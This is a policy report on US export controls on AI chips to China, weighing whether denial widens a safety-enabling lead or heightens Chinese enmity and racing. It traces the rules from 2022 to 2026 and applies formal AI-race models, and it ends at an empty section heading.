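# Whether chip export controls on China make the AI race more or less dangerous

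## What chip controls do and why they might raise or lower danger

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before shipping advanced processors, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022, tightening them several times and loosening them in places. "Chip denial" means using licensing to withhold these goods from a rival.

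Some supporters of chip controls want to keep American military and economic power ahead of China's. Others fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and hope that slowing one competitor will give the other time to be careful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the 2022 rules to several officials and advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford. Critics reply that the controls increase the danger by making China more suspicious, more self-reliant and less willing to work on safety.

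### What compute does and who supplies it

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, thousands of linked chips work for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numerical settings, or parameters, until the model performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more chips as the number of users grows. Developers also need chips for experiments, because they find better training methods largely by trying them out.

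More compute has fairly consistently produced better models for over a decade. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates the pattern with round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in what happens to Chinese competitors.

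The US licensing office can control this trade only because so few firms can make the chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips sold on the open market, while Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. To print the finest circuit patterns, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Each of these firms relies on decades of research. A country that wants to do without them has to reproduce what all of them do, because a factory without the right lithography or memory cannot produce competitive chips in volume. Most of the steps use American technology, which lets the United States extend its licensing to factories abroad.

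China has made little progress on the hardest of these steps, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls. China has no access to extreme ultraviolet machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper from a Georgetown University research centre, had already identified chipmaking equipment as likely to be a highly effective point of control. One reason is that the equipment stays useful to its buyer for longer than chips do. Amodei explained in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that an American provider can cut off rented chips at once, whereas a developer that owns enough chips can make model after model. A country that owns the factories can keep making the chips.

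The controls also don't completely cut China off from advanced chips. In 2026 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China still buys large volumes of advanced AI chips lawfully and gets around the controls by using cloud services to access chips in other countries.

### Racing, and the dangers people have in mind

A race is a competition between a leader and a laggard in which each side gains by arriving first and can go faster by taking less care. Corner-cutting means skipping or shortening safety work, such as testing a model before release, to develop or deploy it sooner.

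People measure the lead in AI by chips, by what the models can do, or in months, and these measures can differ widely. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US tightened its restrictions, yet it puts the current American lead in models at "at least several months". The company also dislikes the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. That objection is fair for trade or military strength but weaker for AI that can help build better AI, because a short lead there might become permanent, as Amodei himself has argued.

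People who call the race dangerous may mean any of four things. One is an accident, in which a developer in a hurry releases a system that it does not understand and cannot control. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of large-scale accidents from AI systems in important parts of the world economy. Much of this danger is shared risk, meaning the chance of an AI disaster that harms both rivals, whoever causes it.

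Another danger is war. RAND also lists geopolitical crises that begin when autonomous military systems fail. Fear could start a war too, because a government that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently defenceless has a reason to act before that happens.

Misuse is the danger that criminals, terrorists or states will use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written that June, Amodei argued that the model showed the cyber danger was already real, and that biological risks might soon follow.

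The last danger is dominance by one state. In the same essay, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He worries about a dominant China, but officials in Beijing can have the same worry about the United States.

A single policy can reduce one of these dangers and increase another. Keeping chips from China might leave fewer actors able to misuse a powerful model, but it might also make a war over Taiwan's chip factories more tempting. This report focuses on accident and war because haste and mistrust between the rivals directly increase both risks, and because both countries would suffer. It considers misuse and dominance where a policy would reduce one of them but make accident or war more likely, or the reverse.

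### From denial to caution

Supporters of the controls argue that denying China chips widens the American lead, that a wider lead leaves room for caution, and that caution produces safer systems. Amodei's January 2025 essay is the best-known defence of the first step. It appeared just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones at a much lower reported cost, which led many commentators to conclude that withholding chips was pointless.

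Amodei answered that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's underlying model, V3, was by his estimate about half as good on the cost curve as American models a year older. Multiplying the two factors, a training cost one-eighth of the American figure would have been on trend, not a sign of a breakthrough. Cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips either, because developers put each saving into a bigger model. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the generation then in wide use, worth about $1 billion. Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and would find $100 billion harder still. He concluded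 that well-enforced controls would determine whether China also had such systems (a "bipolar" world) or only the United States and its allies did (a "unipolar" one).

The essay argues for a lead so that democracies prevail, but does not propose using any of it to slow down. Amodei raised that idea about a week later in the ChinaTalk interview. He argued that if the two countries are level, both will rationally keep pushing, and any American safety law will meet the objection that China will jump ahead, an objection he called "absolutely correct". With a two-year lead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making systems safe. A country can also widen its lead by accelerating, but that uses up the time it wanted for caution, while holding back its rival does not. Amodei was tentative about all of this and said it might be futile.

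In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei proposed using part of a one- or two-year lead over China to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, so that developers could check for deception before they built anything much more powerful. He argued that any slowdown would be essentially impossible if both countries reached powerful AI at the same time.

He expected very powerful AI perhaps as soon as 2026 or 2027, and would bet on reliable interpretability within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, a delay of six months or even two years would not close the gap. Two years would be enough if Anthropic met its more ambitious goal of detecting most model problems by 2027, or if powerful AI came later than he feared.

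The January essay is in deeper tension with the later two. In January, the lead was valuable because AI can help make smarter AI, so a temporary advantage might grow into a lasting one. But a leader has to keep developing AI to gain that lasting advantage, and so can't use the same months to pause for caution.

Not every supporter of controls wants to stop racing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, said the United States should use the time gained from controls to expand allied supply, tighten enforcement and deploy American AI faster than China can deploy its own. It did not list safety work. American companies also race one another, whatever China does. Amodei answers that one law can bind all of them, whereas no law can bind both the United States and China. But in June 2026 he was still asking for such a law, which would require outside testing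 and let the government block dangerous models.

Anthropic's 2026 paper makes the fullest case that a narrow lead is bad for safety. It argues that if Chinese developers were close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that acting now could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

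Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions how much chip controls slow China's AI progress. It argues that progress depends less and less on raw computing power alone, and that developers such as DeepSeek adapt to scarce hardware. Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them also takes compute. If so, efficiency gains help the side with more chips at least as much, provided the other side cannot simply copy them.

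Even if American developers used a lead well, it would protect only against their own mistakes. If they paused for six months, for example, that would not prevent an accident at a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.

### From denial to fear and self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls argue that denying China chips convinces its leaders that the United States means to hold their country down. In their view, Chinese leaders then put more money and urgency into AI and domestic chips, which speeds up the race, and trust American safety proposals less. Once Chinese factories can supply Chinese developers, the United States also loses its leverage, meaning the part of China's AI compute that it can deny or make conditional.

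Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, addresses trust in her post "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a published reply, her central claim is that Americans who merge export controls and AI safety into one cause damage AI safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who presented their work on export controls to Chinese nationals, or assumed that Chinese nationals would support it. She says these researchers overlook that "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's position shapes what they think. If China feels that the United States is containing it, it will be less willing to adopt safety practices that Americans recommend.

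The reply, written by someone who works on export controls, accepts much of this. American researchers reason that everyone wants to avoid extinction, that controls slow the spread of dangerous AI, and that everyone should therefore support controls. They leave out who gets to keep the technology. Controls create winners and losers, and nobody should expect the losers to help.

The reply disagrees on the main point, arguing that controls and cooperation can go on together, partly because different people handle them. Government and RAND work on the controls, while groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and Concordia lead the conversations with Chinese counterparts. It adds that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe, and that assuming they will do nothing about safety without Western help is condescending. By analogy with nuclear weapons, the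 reply ranks containment with some engagement first, containment alone second and engagement alone last.

Chinese self-interest does limit how much harm lost goodwill can do. The nuclear analogy is weaker, because non-proliferation keeps weapons from states that do not have them, and China already trains models close to the best. The reply also concedes that blocking Chinese frontier models needlessly hampers engagement, since current models seemed well below the threshold of danger. It suggests banning chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad, monitored access to cloud computing. Amodei's June 2026 account of Mythos Preview undercuts the premise that current models are far from dangerous, at least for cyberattacks.

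Officials and analysts disagree about whether US strength in AI helps or hurts safety talks with China. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports the US Treasury secretary's view that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. It also reports an objection from Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, that Anthropic never explains how deeper safety engagement would survive the diplomatic consequences of tighter controls. RAND's advice suggests that cooperation in a later emergency might depend on relationships and some trust that experts build now.

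Controls may also push China to become self-sufficient in chips sooner. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, argues that every chip it cannot sell there creates demand for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. When the ChinaTalk interviewer put this to Amodei, he granted that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. He thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Anthropic adds that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls. This shows that China already wanted independence, but the controls could still have changed how fast it moved toward it.

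Both arguments can therefore be right, one for the next few years and the other for the decade after. If Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, are correct that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls, the period in which denial helps may be short. The answer depends on six questions of fact:

- How large a lead in models, in months, does a given lead in chips produce?
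- Do American developers and regulators spend any of that lead on safety, or do they use it to go faster?
- Does a laggard that is short of chips cut more corners, or fewer?
- Do China's leaders read the controls as a threat, and does this change what they do?
- How much sooner does denial bring Chinese chips that can replace American ones?
- Which comes first, the AI systems for which caution matters most or the day when China no longer needs American chips?

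## Which rule is being judged, and against what alternative

The US government changed or restated the limits on what China could buy or rent at least eight times between October 2022 and November 2026, though people speak of "the chip controls" as one policy. A claim such as "the controls failed" can therefore be true of only some versions.

### The first rule and the chips it missed

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's licensing office, began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips to China. In its announcement, BIS cited military uses, including weapons of mass destruction and faster military decisions, as well as human rights abuses. In a 2024 rule, BIS summed up its concern as the "national security and foreign policy risks of AI".

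The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore built the H800, which had the processing speed of its leading H100 chip but slower links, and sold it to China lawfully until October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is therefore good evidence about the 2022 rule, but much weaker evidence about what Chinese developers can do under stricter ones.

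### How the 2023 rule measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. BIS dropped the test of link speed and adopted two measures of processing:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying that rate by the bit length puts the results on one scale. BIS uses the highest result the chip can reach.

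A data-centre chip falls in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A less restricted class covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Sellers could ship chips in the less restricted class to China only after notifying BIS and waiting for its answer. The density test stops a manufacturer from dividing a powerful processor into several small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and wiring them together.

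The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip of 814 square millimetres. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4. Each is more than three times its limit.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip of the same size, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is 2.9. Its TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density was below the 3.2 threshold that applied to chips with a lower TPP, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

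The thresholds restricted training much more than inference because neither measure counts memory speed. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 can match the H100 on some inference work.

The 2023 rule also covered more countries, and it required licences for chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were. Chinese companies could still buy chips below the thresholds and rent better ones abroad.

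### Memory, factories and the rest of the world

In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign firms make with American technology. BIS said it wanted to hold back China's production of advanced chips for military use. The memory control did not apply to memory already mounted on a processor that was legal to sell, so China could still buy H20s with 96 gigabytes of it attached, even though it could not buy the memory separately for Huawei's chips.

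Since 2023, an exemption had also let a few foreign chipmakers send most American equipment to their Chinese plants without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the end of this exemption in August 2025, according to its *News and Updates*. It said it would license the firms to keep those plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the chip trade worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended chip licensing to nearly every country and added a control on the unpublished parameters of the most advanced closed models. China could still download open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Close allies could buy chips freely, embargoed countries such as China still faced license denial, and the rest received quotas. The law firm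 Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the standard quota as 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is 15,800 TPP per chip, almost exactly the rating of one H100.

The rule barely operated. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, as described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

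### Stopping and restarting sales in 2025 and 2026

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia told investors in a filing that officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter also covered other chips with the H20's memory or link speed, which TPP does not measure. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. The first came in August, with an arrangement for the government to take 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

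BIS did not change its published thresholds during these four months, so anyone reading only the regulations would miss both the ban and its reversal.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence for such exports unless the applicant showed a strong reason to grant it. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip was already on sale in the United States, has a TPP below 21,000, and has a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

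| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence policy for exports from the US to China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

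The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders and that its total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China and six other countries.

The new policy applies only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. A Chinese developer therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

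BIS justified the January rule as necessary to maintain American "technological superiority". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. In 2022, by contrast, BIS had treated American superiority as a reason to refuse exports of this class of chip.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had left companies unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it did. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes this as closing an ambiguity, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) treats the requirement as never having lapsed. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore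 needed a licence to buy H100s but could still rent them from a Singaporean owner.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. For the first four years of the controls, a Chinese developer could therefore legally rent chips that it was barred from buying.

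On 16 November 2026 BIS narrowed this opening with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and published it on the 19th. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. That threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million TPP, so a Chinese company renting a cluster that size would be well over the limit.

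Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts, and BIS adds up the capacity of several sites only if they are linked to work as a unit. How much the rule cuts Chinese access will depend partly on how well BIS can detect a customer splitting its work across separate sites.

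### No rule has AI safety as its purpose

BIS has justified all of these measures by national security, foreign policy or American technological leadership. The diffusion rule came closest to a safety purpose. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to give advanced models and chips to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", mainly to prevent misuse by malicious users. The November 2026 rule directly targets the training of advanced models, but only by certain companies. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS wrote that the rule would hinder "companies headquartered in countries of concern" from training these models on American chips.

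The controls could reduce accidents even if no one intended them to, but they do not require American developers to use a lead for testing, or Chinese buyers of H200s to show that they test their models for dangerous behaviour. If denying China chips makes AI development more careful, it must do so through other laws or developers' own choices. The stated purposes also give Chinese officials little reason to see the controls as a safety measure.

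### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Several bills would turn parts of this policy into law. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that support for them grew in November after allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. His was the last lawmaker's approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain. None of the bills had become law by 5 December.

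The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security already refuses such sales by default, so the bill would mainly stop the administration from changing that policy.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some way of checking where exported chips are. The department could choose inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. A chip's signal can reveal roughly where it is because data takes time to travel. If a chip responds to a server within ten milliseconds, it can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre-optic cable.

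The chip industry's trade association called chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia staff privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text allows "periodic" inspections, and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. If the department chose periodic inspections, the law could be in force and still catch few smugglers.

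The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power to regulate rented computing. The November rule covers much of what the bill would, but BIS could withdraw it, as it withdrew the diffusion rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's legal assertions contestable.

### Compared with what?

Judging a single rule also requires choosing a baseline, the policy to compare it with. The four main candidates are unrestricted sale, sale of older or weaker chips, denial with leaks, and tight denial. US policy was close to unrestricted sale before October 2022. Selling H800s, H20s and H200s counts as sale of older or weaker chips. In the spring of 2025, the policy was denial with leaks, since H20 sales had stopped but smuggling and renting had not. The United States has never achieved tight denial.

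Suppose American developers have 100 units of compute and Chinese factories supply China with 10. These figures and the others below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Policy | China's total compute | American lead in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sale | 60 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Sale of older chips | 30 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Denial with leaks | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Tight denial | 10 | 10 to 1 |

Denial with leaks triples the lead compared with unrestricted sale, but halves it compared with tight denial. Someone who believes that a bigger lead makes developers more careful would therefore say that the same policy made the race safer in the first comparison and more dangerous in the second. The figures also cover only one year. If denial leads China to build more factories, the 10 units will grow.

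The right baseline depends on the decision. If the question is whether the United States should have started the controls in 2022, the baseline is unrestricted sale. A member of Congress voting on the AI Overwatch Act should compare the bill with the policy of December 2026, under which the government already presumes it will deny export licenses for Blackwell chips and allows some H200 sales.

Rules also do not always work as written. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded its blacklist to cover companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. It suspended this rule after about six weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Penalties can come years after a violation. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, illegally shipped machines to a blacklisted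 Chinese company in 2021 and 2022, and agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million.

Case-by-case review makes the rule's text an even poorer guide to how the rule works in practice, because BIS could grant every application or none. According to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), documents show the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies, and federal investigators are looking into whether other chips were illegally rerouted.

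Weak enforcement affects the two main arguments about the controls differently. The American lead depends on how many chips China actually gets, so every smuggled or rented chip reduces it. Chinese fear may depend more on what Washington announces. A strict but poorly enforced rule could therefore cause most of the alarm that a well-enforced one would, while producing much less of the lead.

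## Calculating when a larger lead makes the leader more careful

Chip denial can widen the American lead and also make China more afraid of losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a way to weigh these two effects. It models how much teams cut back on safety when they race to build the first very powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and later models of AI races build on it.

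### How the model works

Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

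Capability and safety share one scale, so a laggard that trails by 0.30 in capability can catch up only by accepting a chance of disaster 30 percentage points higher than the leader's.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race more than corner-cutting does. They then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, in three cases that differ in what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to two teams with µ = 1. Safety can never exceed 1.

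| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster at e = 0.60 | Chance of disaster at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | µ ÷ 2e | 17% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | c ÷ (1 + e) | 58% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | Leader: lead ÷ e | 48% | 67% |

If neither team knows anything, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, but this matters only if it wins, which happens half the time. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ ÷ (2e).

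A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. If both teams' capabilities are public, the danger is greatest when the teams are close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that the safest of the three cases was always the one in which neither team knows either capability, including its own.

The public case is the natural starting point for analyzing the United States and China, because each country can test many of the models the other releases.

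### Why the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity

Call the capability lead Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The laggard can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be just under s − Δ, since that is the chance that its AI works. If it concedes instead, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, or s(1 − e) on average. Undercutting the leader pays when

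s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. If its lead is at least as large as enmity, it chooses s = 1.

With a lead of 0.30 and enmity of 0.60, the leader's safety is 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50. The laggard would get 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 by undercutting and 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 by conceding, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.70, the laggard would get almost 0.40 by undercutting and only 0.28 by conceding, so it would cut corners to win.

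Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the laggard's enmity affects this comparison. For chip policy, the result therefore depends on how bad an American victory looks to Beijing, not on how much Washington fears a Chinese victory.

### What the rule implies for chip denial

Denial raises the leader's safety only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. In this example, denial raises the lead by 50% in every case, from 0.30 to 0.45, while the Chinese reaction varies.

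| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Denial, mild reaction | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Denial, break-even reaction | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Denial, strong reaction | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 55% |

The result depends heavily on how hostile the two countries already were. A rise of 0.15 in enmity is a 75 percent increase from 0.20 but only a 19 percent increase from 0.80. If Beijing already regards an American victory as close to a disaster, denial should therefore help, because enmity has little room to grow. It is riskier if relations are still fairly good.

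The harm from a hostile reaction is also limited, because even a laggard that takes no precautions cannot overtake a leader whose safety is below Δ. In the example, a lead above 0.50 would leave the leader safer than before denial, however hostile China became. A hostile reaction can cancel the safety benefit only of small increases in the lead.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) attribute enmity to two sources. States may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would badly harm a state's security. They expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners over a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. Denying a country chips could increase enmity in both ways. It may look hostile, and it may also make losing worse, since a country without chips would struggle to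 build its own version of the technology afterwards.

### When the better team can still lose

In the Armstrong model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. The higher the decisiveness, m, the less luck matters and the more a small advantage in score raises the chance of winning. With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5 and 99 percent of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, as in the Armstrong model.

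More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners then greatly improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It raised spending sharply and put relatively less into safety. If AI follows the same course, the Δ/e rule will describe the last stage of the race better than the early ones.

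Luck also changes the effect of learning a rival's position. Two states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety steeply if they discover they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that at high enmity, public knowledge was at least as dangerous as private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this holds only in very decisive races. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6.

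Chip controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide smuggled chips and rented computing power. That secrecy would add to the danger in an early, uncertain race, but it might reduce the danger in a close and decisive one.

### When the choice is to pause or race

Governments may be unable to adjust safety in small steps, so *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states with only two options as they approach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work). Each state can pause, which is assumed to be completely safe, or race, with an assumed 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

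Their model also includes a cost of losing control, C, expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Armstrong and colleagues treated a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity, but Roussel and colleagues allow it to be many times worse. A state pauses if C is above a threshold that depends on the capability lead and on technological uncertainty, σ. In the formulas, σ has the opposite effect to decisiveness, so a high σ makes the stronger state less sure to win.

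The table works out their thresholds for maximum enmity and σ = 0.1. Each entry is the lowest C at which the state pauses.

| Capability lead | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Leader, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, as in the Armstrong model, because it will probably win even if it slows down. But the laggard becomes less willing to pause, because it will probably lose unless it races.

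Suppose both states put C at 2. If they are level, each does what it expects the other to do, so either both pause and the chance of catastrophe is 0, or both race and it is 15 percent. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. The laggard then wins about 38 percent of the time, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 6 percent. Widening the lead therefore lowers the risk if both states would otherwise have raced, and raises it if both would otherwise have paused.

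Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the laggard's threshold at that lead from 3.6 to 1.6, and both states pause. A laggard that is unsure whether a sprint would work has less reason to try one. Beijing would have more reason to sprint if it became convinced that superintelligence is near and that chips decide who gets it, and American officials who defend chip controls in those terms may be convincing it of both.

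### Testing the assumptions against chip policy

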